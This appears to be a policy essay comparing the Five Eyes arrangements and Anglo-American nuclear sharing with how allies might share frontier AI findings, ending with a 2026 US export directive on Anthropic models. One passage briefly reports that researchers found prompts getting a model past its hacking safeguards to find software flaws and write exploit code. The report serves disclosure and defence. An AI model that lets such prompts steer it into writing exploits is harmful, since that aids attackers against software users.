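The disclosures by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, in 2013 tested the common security rules. British officials told a court that one batch of the files contained about 58,000 secret British intelligence documents, so an American contractor had compromised British secrets on a scale that few British employees could have managed. None of the Five Eyes is known to have left or stopped the general exchange. Outside the group, Indonesia suspended cooperation with Australia after learning that Australian spies had targeted its president's phone, and in 2015 Germany's foreign intelligence service temporarily stopped passing internet traffic to the NSA when the Americans would not justify their search terms. *The Five Eyes Have Global Reach and So Do Their Opponents* (2026) recounts how opponents have since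 challenged the Five Eyes in courts and legislatures.

Canada made a narrower cut, and the rest of the exchange continued. Its signals intelligence agency stopped sending partners certain metadata, meaning records of who contacted whom, after it discovered that it had not properly removed details identifying Canadians.

Ukraine, which has never belonged to the Five Eyes, has had less reliable access to American intelligence. In March 2025, a few days after Presidents Trump and Zelenskyy argued at the White House, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. Accounts differed on whether the pause covered all intelligence or mainly intelligence used to choose targets. The United States also suspended Ukraine's access to a US government service that supplied satellite images from Maxar, an American company. European governments could still share their own intelligence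 but could not fully replace American satellites. Sharing resumed once Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

In October 2026, Washington threatened to cut off Ukraine's intelligence again. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026) cites a CNN report that the administration might suspend intelligence and European purchases of American weapons for Kyiv unless Ukraine stopped its deep strikes on Russian energy sites. Two days later, according to The New Voice of Ukraine, the Washington Post described a threat to cut off all intelligence immediately. Zelenskyy then told an American broadcaster that sharing had stopped for a time and resumed, but Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, denied any pause. Ammon News' *Rubio denies US paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2026) also reported that some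 Russian strikes had arrived without warning, which made Ukrainian officials wonder whether sharing had stopped. The threats are fairly well attested, but the interruption is not. Even if there was no pause, a recipient that cannot tell whether its intelligence has been cut off has little basis for planning its defences.

Allies have also withheld information from the United States. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with the Americans, partly because of concerns about politicisation and human rights. They still described working relations as good. The following month CNN reported that Britain had stopped supplying information about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to take part in American strikes that it considered illegal. Rubio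 called the report false, and the British government would not discuss it. By CNN's account, Britain withdrew help only for that operation and continued its other intelligence sharing.

Canada remains a member of the Five Eyes, but in February 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly warned Canada's finance minister that Trump was considering removing the country from the partnership. In *Kicking Canada out of Five Eyes and NORAD?*, Lagassé (2025) found it hard to judge how serious the threat was and advised Ottawa to assume that Trump might act on it, even though it would be self-defeating.

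These cases suggest that governments find it easier to cut off a recipient than a co-producer. New Zealand kept its access to intercepts because removing it would have left a hole in its partners' coverage, whereas Washington could pause supplies to Ukraine without an equivalent loss. However, the administration that threatened Canada is more willing than its predecessors to accept such losses, which weakens the comparison. By September 2026, the Atlantic Council was warning that the United States could itself be shut out of intelligence networks it had built. More autonomy would protect allies from another sudden pause, but they would have to duplicate a lot of work, which the founders of the arrangement were trying to avoid.

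### Whether the model carries over to AI

The five governments already speak together about AI in public. In June 2026 they jointly warned of the threat from AI and urged companies to adopt it (Berger, 2026, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*). The United States had already put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced model, so the other four were advising their companies to use a technology whose best examples Washington had just restricted. A UKUSA agreement for AI would need to do better than this, and whether it could depends on how far the conditions behind the original agreement hold.

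The most important difference is that every partner in signals intelligence collects something, while most allies produce no frontier model. On capability findings, they would be recipients like Ukraine rather than contributors like New Zealand. Defenders of the analogy can reply that allies need not contribute models, just as Canada did not need to match the NSA. A country could instead bring testing skill, a place in the chip supply chain, electricity or intelligence about its own region.

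Testing skill is the most persuasive of these for Britain. AISI could take on agreed tasks much as the codebreakers did. But AISI needs an American company's permission to test closed models, while GCHQ could listen from Hong Kong without it. The Americans who trained at Bletchley Park in 1943 also learned to do the whole job themselves, whereas testers learn to examine models, which leaves them some way from being able to build one. British testers need nobody's consent to test models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, so their contribution there is as independent as GCHQ's interception was.

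The chip supply chain would give other countries a strong claim to join an AI partnership. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korea makes much of the memory they need, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. None of these countries is in the Five Eyes. If contribution decided membership, an AI partnership would have quite different members from the signals one, including the Dutch, whose intelligence services have grown warier of Washington. These countries' governments would also have to get the useful information, such as who is ordering what, from companies.

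Electricity is a weaker contribution. A country with plenty of it, such as Canada, can attract data centres and bargain over the terms, but like Britain it would probably learn little about how they are used. Regional intelligence best fits the old model of signals intelligence sharing. These governments have exchanged this kind of intelligence for decades, so sharing an Australian report on a chip broker in Southeast Asia, or a Japanese one on a Chinese laboratory, would not need a new kind of partnership.

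Ownership is a bigger obstacle than unequal contribution. British and American agencies intercepted the messages themselves, so they could promise to share them. The US government cannot make that promise about test results if a developer can veto their release. Some minor provisions of the UKUSA texts did concern companies. For instance, if one agency could use a device royalty-free and gave it to the other, the recipient might still have to pay the owner. The ban on passing intelligence to commercial users would also be awkward, because a finding about a dangerous model often has to reach its developer, and sometimes a competitor whose model has the same flaw, before anyone can fix the problem.

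UKUSA covered the communications of outsiders, so assessments of Chinese AI and intelligence about smuggled chips would fit its pattern. A finding about an American model, however, concerns one partner's own industry, and its closest equivalent in the old agreement is an intelligence method. If the NSA used an unreleased model to decipher a foreign ministry's messages, then by the logic of the published rules, Britain could expect to receive the messages, but the NSA could keep the model's workings to itself. The current rules are secret and may be different.

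The United States has another precedent for excluding a new field such as frontier AI from the information it shares with allies. Under a 1950 policy in the US State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information*, Britain and the United States would exchange classified military information fully and frankly, except in fields they had already excluded. Either government could exclude a newly developed field later by notifying the other.

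The duty to notify is nonetheless worth copying. Under the ordinary disclosure rules, an ally may never learn that a finding about a frontier model exists. If the United States adopted the UKUSA rule on methods, it could still withhold the finding, but it would have to tell Britain or Australia that it was doing so and roughly why the finding mattered. The ally could then test its own networks or press the developer for access. The developer would probably have to consent even to this limited notice, and an American official would decide how much detail it gave.

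## What nuclear sharing shows

The signals intelligence partnership between the United States and Britain survived the end of the Second World War almost intact, but their nuclear cooperation broke down within a year of Hiroshima, and Britain did not fully regain it until 1958. Those years are useful evidence for frontier AI because the United States had shut a close ally out of a technology they had developed together.

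### From partnership to cut-off

President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill combined their countries' bomb projects in the *Quebec Agreement* of August 1943, reasoning that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic in wartime would be wasteful. Each government promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling a third party about it.

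The agreement limited what the two sides shared. Members of the joint Combined Policy Committee and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything they knew, and scientists could exchange results with others working on the same part of the project. The committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing information about the design, construction and operation of large plants, based on whether sharing would help finish the bomb sooner. Churchill also let the American president decide what industrial benefits Britain would get after the war.

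*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later account by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, describes how the United States and Britain fell out. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers promised one another "full and effective cooperation". Britain soon announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and asked for American help. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant helping to build plants. British Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up atomic projects at home during the war and was entitled to help in restarting them. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less on information. Canada also read the promise broadly. Its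 embassy told the U.S. State Department (1946) that Canada had given the Americans full information on its own work during and after the war.

Congress settled the argument with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the Act barred exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. Congress apparently did not know what Roosevelt had promised. Minutes published by the U.S. State Department show that in 1947 Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson was still discussing with the British and Canadians what to do if he had to tell congressional committees about the wartime agreements.

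Britain regained some access to American nuclear information because it had uranium the United States needed. Under an interim deal of July 1946, the two countries split newly available ore equally, so it piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 they and Canada agreed on new terms, known as the modus vivendi. These gave the United States most of the ore and provided for the three governments to exchange information in nine areas. They also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its say over the use of the bomb. Arneson admitted that the Americans then shared less in the nine areas than Britain wanted, mainly because of the 1946 Act.

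Britain tested its own bomb off Western Australia in October 1952.

### How Congress reopened the exchange

Officials can decide to share most American secrets with an ally, but the law defines Restricted Data by subject, and Congress controls how it can be shared abroad. The 1954 revision of the Act, reproduced in CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended*, barred all exchange of Restricted Data with other nations except under its section on international cooperation. For military cooperation, that section requires a formal agreement, a partner that is contributing substantially to mutual defence, and a presidential finding that sharing will promote the common defence without unreasonable risk.

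Congress permitted the sharing of nuclear information in stages, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. In 1954 it allowed exchanges on civilian uses, and let the Defense Department give allies the information they needed to plan their defences, train their forces and assess an enemy's nuclear capabilities. It still prohibited giving them important information about the design of a weapon's nuclear components. On 2 July 1958 it removed that prohibition and added a separate provision for exchanging weapons data. A country qualifies for the weapons exchange only if it "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" and needs the data to improve them.

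Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, so it could meet the requirement, and it signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States the next day, 3 July 1958. West Germany, which had no bomb, got an agreement with a very similar title (*Abkommen zwischen der Regierung der Vereinigten Staaten von Amerika und der Regierung*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1960), but American law did not allow that agreement to include an exchange of weapons designs.

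The requirement of substantial progress was reasonable because giving designs to a country that already had the bomb created no new nuclear power, and such a country could offer something in return. It still looks perverse, since it rewarded a country for doing what the 1946 Act had tried to make difficult. It also meant that an ally had to repeat much of the American work before it could qualify.

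The Mutual Defence Agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom remains in force. On 25 July 2024 the two governments signed an amendment that removed the end date for transfers of nuclear materials and equipment, according to *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM). The version of the agreement that IPFM calls current includes this amendment. Seven members of the British Parliament sought a debate because they believed the extension violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*.

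These restrictions need not apply to intelligence about foreign nuclear programmes. Another provision of the U.S. Code lets the energy department and the Director of National Intelligence jointly remove it from Restricted Data, so that intelligence agencies can handle it under their own rules. So even in the nuclear field, American law makes it easier to share secrets about an adversary's weapons than about America's own.

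### What other NATO members may learn

Most NATO members would never build a bomb but still had to plan for nuclear war. The alliance made an agreement on atomic information in 1955 and replaced it with a fuller one in 1964, whose text is on the Dutch government's website, Overheid.nl (1965). The United States provides the information that it judges members need for four purposes:

- making defence plans
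- training people to use atomic weapons and defend against them
- assessing what enemies can do
- developing aircraft, missiles and other delivery systems that fit the weapons

The agreement rules out any transfer of nuclear weapons or their parts. Other members with atomic information share it "to the extent they deem necessary", so most of the information goes from the United States to its allies.

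For decades the detailed list of what the United States could share was secret. The Netherlands published it in Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag* (2020). The list includes the effects of nuclear explosions on buildings, equipment and people, the safety features of particular weapons, and the information needed to recover a weapon after an accident. It also includes the number, location and explosive power of the weapons the United States could make available to NATO. It leaves out military reactors and naval propulsion.

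The United States closely supervises how this information is handled. Each document is marked ATOMAL, and recipients normally need American permission to copy any classified Secret or above. Every year they must count their documents and report any losses to Washington. NATO inspectors check recipients' security at least once a year and send their findings to the United States. One member may pass the information to another only with American authorisation. Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* lists 31 countries as parties, including Finland and Sweden, which joined in 2024.

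This is probably a better model for AI than the Mutual Defence Agreement. Allies get the information they need to protect themselves without learning how to build the weapon. Under an AI equivalent, they would learn which defences a model can defeat and how quickly, but would not receive its weights or training methods. Separating the two kinds of information would be harder for AI, because a full record of how a model broke into a network could serve as instructions for doing it again, whereas a report on blast damage does little to help its reader make a bomb.

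### Agreeing on what to publish

After the 1946 Act, the three wartime partners still held many of the same secrets, so anything one of them published was no longer secret for the others. American scientists had written a guide to what could be released, and Britain and Canada adopted it. In November 1947 the three governments held a conference in Washington to revise the guide, and they issued a common version the following March, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999). They met roughly once a year for some time afterwards, and held the tenth conference in Ottawa in 1974.

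Scientists made most of the judgements about what nuclear information to release. Manley, a physicist who helped to run the American system, wrote that scientists themselves had refereed the contest between security and openness. Quist found that about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed documents for the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1947 and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of about 1,200. The standards were fairly practical. Before the US government published its official account of the bomb project in August 1945, it asked whether a fact had any real bearing on making bombs. It could still release a fact that did, provided about 15 competent scientists in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year. The commission later asked whether release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's.

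The conferences could agree to release quite a lot of information. Time reported that a joint guide had cleared information on building low-power reactors, while facts about weapons and large plutonium reactors stayed secret. *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*, from New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, reports that the United States and Britain together lifted the secrecy on fusion energy research in 1958. The conferences covered information the three countries already shared, and each government still had to approve changes to the rules, so allies did not get a vote over American secrets in general.

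One of the British delegates in November 1947 was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Commission confirmed his attendance in a statement of 3 February 1950, reprinted in the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). Fuchs had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from 1944 to 1946, so he already knew much of what the delegates were discussing, but he could have learned which facts the three governments most wanted to protect. The conferences continued after his arrest. The next was due to open within days at Harwell, the British laboratory where he had led the theoretical physics division, according to Papers Past's *Talks on Atom Secrets*.

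### What the cut-off achieved

Britain built a bomb despite the 1946 Act, and probably would have built one without it, since it had announced its plutonium reactors before Congress passed the law. But the Act made the work slower and more expensive, because British engineers had to work out for themselves what American engineers already knew. Attlee had asked for American information because it would help Britain solve its problems faster. The two governments had agreed in 1943 that duplicating plants was a waste, but after 1946 Britain had to build its own.

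The Act did not stop the Soviet Union, the country Congress feared most, from testing its first bomb in August 1949, and France tested one in 1960. The delay may still have been worthwhile, and sharing with Britain might have made it harder to refuse France and others, but neither claim can be tested. Brown, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a divide in American opinion at the time between people who believed the country had a secret it could keep and people who thought only technical and industrial barriers stood in a rival's way. The British and Soviet tests were better evidence for the second view.

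The Act also could not undo what British scientists had already learned. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote that the British mission there had access to all the laboratory's information and reports. Several members of the mission, including Fuchs, returned to Britain to work on its programme.

Espionage is the best argument for excluding Britain. When Fuchs joined the American project, the British government certified that he was trustworthy, and the Americans did not investigate him themselves because they thought it improper to question a sovereign ally's vetting. They also accepted Britain's vetting of Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo. May was convicted of passing secrets to the Soviets. Pontecorvo disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950, although the Joint Committee had no proof that he had spied before then. The Committee estimated that Fuchs, May, Pontecorvo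 and an American, David Greenglass, had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, thought that Fuchs alone might have saved the Soviets a year.

Fuchs's spying is a weak justification for the Act's exclusion of allies, because Congress passed it more than three years before anyone in Washington knew about him, and he had collected his American secrets before it took effect. May's arrest in early 1946 is a better justification, because Congress was then debating the bill. But Greenglass was an American soldier, so excluding foreigners would not have kept him out. The Joint Committee also reported that American scientists almost unanimously believed the bomb would have taken materially longer without their British and Canadian colleagues. Better vetting would have addressed the danger more directly than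 exclusion did. NATO later took roughly this approach, with common standards for investigating people and regular inspections.

Fuchs's arrest did more damage to the alliance than his spying. In November 1949 Attlee told Parliament that talks on renewed cooperation had made good progress and would resume that month (Hansard, 1949). Fuchs was arrested a few weeks later. Members of Congress immediately predicted more opposition to sharing weapons secrets with Britain and Canada (*Official U.S. Discussions*, Papers Past), and Quist considers the case a major reason that exchanges then shrank. In 1951 Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had worked on the political side of the three-country atomic talks, fled to the Soviet Union. The British government told Parliament that he had no access to confidential technical information (Hansard, 1951).

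For AI, this suggests that an ally with careless security can lose access for years, even if excluding it does little to stop the adversary. A British official who leaked an American company's test results would give both Washington and the company a reason to stop sharing, and the company could act without waiting for Congress.

### How far AI differs from the bomb

The US government owned the wartime bomb project and its secrets. Companies built and ran much of the project under government contract, and officials consulted 12 of them about what to declassify. The president could promise Britain information about a plutonium plant, and Congress could forbid sharing it. Today a developer owns its model and can refuse to show it to the American or British government. Whether the US government could take control of such knowledge is a separate legal question. It might do so by treating the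 knowledge as classified from the moment it is created, as it does Restricted Data.

A bomb also needs uranium or plutonium. Officials could count the ore, and Britain bargained with its share in 1948. AI's nearest equivalent is compute, but once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the weights as often as it likes, and if it publishes them, anyone can download them. The countries now best placed to bargain as Britain did are those in the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan.

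Nuclear secrets also lasted longer than AI secrets are likely to. According to the US energy department, as Quist reports, the government did not finish declassifying information on civilian nuclear power until 1959. Britain could spend six years reproducing American work and still find the result valuable. Downloadable AI models can catch up with closed ones within months, so an ally that regained access to a finding after 12 years would find it obsolete.

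Finally, few people understood the most important nuclear secrets. The Joint Committee estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the wartime project, but that only a few hundred knew enough to give the Soviets broad, vital information. A conference of scientists from three countries could cover most of the field. AI researchers are spread across rival companies and universities in many countries, including China, and publish much of what they find. If three allied governments agreed to keep a technique secret, researchers in a fourth country could still publish it.

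One can accept all these differences and still find the precedent instructive. The exchange broke down because leaders had made a vague promise in private, the two sides read it differently, and a legislature that had apparently not heard of it passed a law that made the promise nearly worthless. The bomb's physics and raw materials do not explain the breakdown, so American promises to share AI findings could fail in the same way. The speed of AI makes this worse, because the information could go out of date during even a short interruption. The joint guide of 1948 and the NATO agreement were more durable because they spelled out what the parties could share or publish, and neither required the United States to hand over a weapon design.

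This reply is convincing about the form an AI agreement should take. A written list of what allies may receive, with Congress's knowledge, would be safer than another promise of full cooperation. But the reply does not overcome the developer's veto, because the United States already owned the information about weapons effects that it agreed to give NATO.

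## Whether governments can keep a company's knowledge secret

When an American developer discovers through its own tests that its model can break into hardened networks, the US government usually cannot classify the discovery. Obama's 2009 order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned. An agency controls information if it has the authority to regulate who sees it, and it has no such authority over a company's own tests. If the developer sends the results to CAISI, officials can classify the analysis they write, but the developer can still publish its own copy of the results, which could include facts that are classified in the government's analysis.

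A government owns the result of a test it runs itself. If NSA staff test a borrowed model, the developer's engineers may need clearances to learn what their own product did. An official who wants to keep a finding secret therefore has a good reason to run the test instead of asking the company for its results.

### Other ways to impose secrecy

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data includes "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, whoever produced it. Lawyers call it "born secret" because no official has to classify it. If an AI developer tests whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon, and the model answers well, the transcript is probably Restricted Data under the Act's wording. No similar law covers hacking or biology, so Congress would have to pass one.

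Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. It can do so even if the inventor paid for all the work, though the inventor can claim compensation. The orders last a year and are renewable, and several thousand are in force. But the government typically learns of these inventions from patent applications. AI developers can protect their training methods by keeping them secret instead of applying for patents, and test results are not inventions.

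Governments can impose stricter secrecy by contract if the company agrees. A government that commissions research can classify the results, and it can require anyone who wants a clearance to agree to lifelong secrecy. In 1980 the US Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up his earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review, although the government's case did not rely on the book containing secrets. A developer might accept strict terms for its staff to win government business, but it could refuse them if it did not want the work.

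Export controls do not require a company's consent, and they apply to technology that the company developed with its own money. Their weakness is that they restrict foreigners' access and mostly exempt information that is already public. The US government can use them to stop a developer from lending a model to an ally, but it can less easily use them to stop the developer from telling the world what the model can do.

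British officials face similar limits. The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds public servants, government contractors and people who receive leaks from them, so it could cover a tester at AISI but not a Google DeepMind engineer in London who works only with the company's own information. Britain can also restrict the publication of patent applications, and a 1946 law restricts what private citizens may disclose about nuclear plants. The National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to take a trade secret on behalf of a foreign power, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. That protects companies against spies, but ministers cannot use it to stop a company from disclosing its own secrets. Britain has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule, because its export law mostly depends on whether technology leaves the country, not on the nationality of the person who sees it.

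### Bombs, ciphers and centrifuges

The US government tested the "born secret" rule in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a clearance, had written an article about how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He pieced the design together from published material, interviews and factory tours. The government sued to stop publication, and in March Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom of speech.

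The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher found a report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much of the design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September, the government abandoned its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether Congress can make privately developed knowledge secret from the moment it is created. A similar law for AI would face the same constitutional doubt and would cover a technology that hundreds of millions of people use for ordinary work.

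The NSA had no such law for cryptography and tried persuasion. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which allows people who have never met to communicate secretly over an open line. The next year, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen warned a professional society that presenting such work at international meetings might break export law. In 1978 the government imposed invention secrecy orders on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and a voice scrambler invented by a group in Seattle. Both orders caused public controversy, and officials soon lifted them.

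The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for a compromise. A study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. Some researchers submitted papers, but the agency could only ask them to withhold material. In 1989 Xerox decided not to publish an encryption paper by its employee Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. But one of the paper's outside reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet.

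GCHQ meanwhile kept the same kind of secret almost perfectly. James Ellis, one of its staff, had worked out the principle of public-key cryptography by 1970. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson each found a practical method, Cocks in 1973 and Williamson in 1974. Diffie and Hellman published the equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976, and three researchers at MIT independently discovered the equivalent of Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until 1997. Nobody leaked it, but its value as a secret lasted only two to six years. Export controls on encryption in the 1990s did little better. The security researcher Peter Girnus cites them as an example of software controls that generally failed (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Supporters of the encryption program PGP got around the controls by printing its source code in books, which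 they could legally export, and scanning the pages in Europe.

The gas centrifuge is a better precedent for governments that want allies to keep a secret. It spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind of uranium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and a centrifuge plant is small enough to hide. In 1960 the United States asked West Germany and the Netherlands to classify the work that companies and institutes there were doing on centrifuges for civilian fuel, and both agreed. The United States thus obtained secrecy for knowledge it did not own, held partly by private firms in other countries. The classification mainly protected later improvements, because the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe had already described the basic machine in an unclassified American report that year.

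Secrecy protected the centrifuge designs for about 14 years. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in 1972 after a cursory security check. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and the names of the firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan still needed several years and a lot of European equipment to make the machines work, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The detailed engineering stayed secret much longer than the idea of public-key cryptography because it was harder to reinvent, but one badly vetted employee was enough to expose it.

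### The June 2026 directive

The US government made its most direct attempt to keep a company's AI from foreigners on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

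Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, responded with an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's export control bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the department had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model. He feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might use the models, according to a Reuters account in Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

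The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats a release to a Canadian employee in San Francisco as an export to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. Anthropic's own foreign staff therefore lost access too. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

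Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and complained that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the restriction would last until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps a few weeks.

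Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, found no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. The department had advised businesses in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

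The government's best reply is that access to a model can leak the technology behind it. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed export rule does not cover the running version. On this reading, the government has a strong case for stopping a foreign employee from copying Fable's weights but a weak one for stopping a hospital in Leeds from sending Fable a question. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

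The facts were disputed as well. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix a serious vulnerability or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in the Amazon report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it. Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

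Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 stayed under export controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return Anthropic agreed to search for security weaknesses, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

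Nobody outside the negotiations learned what standard the government had applied. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warned that companies may be less open about vulnerabilities if openness can lead to a recall. The fear is reasonable, although Anthropic itself responded by promising to share more with the US government: earlier access to important models, prompt notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and threat reports before publication. It made no matching promise to allied governments.

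The directive also kept little secret. Anthropic announced it the same evening, and Bloomberg published the confidential letter four days later. Nothing about the models had become classified, so the company could still publicly describe what they could and could not do. The government had shown that it could stop foreigners from using a model, but not that it could stop them from learning about it.

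### How allies reacted

The order treated British and Chinese intelligence officers alike. Britain spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* repeated a source's remark to the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, and reported that any relaxation was likely to apply to every country at once. Narayan said that the most advanced AI in the world had been "cut off for everyone in Britain". AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but the order still applied to Britain. Defenders of the order could fairly reply that allies were not the target. By some accounts, officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether, and a ban on foreigners was the legal means they had.

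The European Union had access for even less time. Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order closed off the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). French President Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some regards, but accepted that it was a wake-up call about the dangers of AI. A European Commission spokesman told Al Jazeera that a solution should not discriminate against partners, in an article the Dominican Republic Post reprinted as *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

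At the G7 summit in France that week, several governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Diplomats told Rose, Rinke and Payne that the partners might be countries or companies (*Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). Lutnick approved his list of trusted partners nine days after the summit ended, and every organisation on it was American. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners after the order ended.

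Allies complained but did not retaliate. In the last full week of June, with the order still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and minerals, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Allies also looked for alternatives. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, reported that a group of British defence and industrial firms had announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Such a model would take years to build, and few people would expect it to match the American ones. In the meantime allies remained exposed to decisions made by Washington and by the companies themselves. Anthropic, for example, later released Mythos 5.1 without prior testing by AISI.

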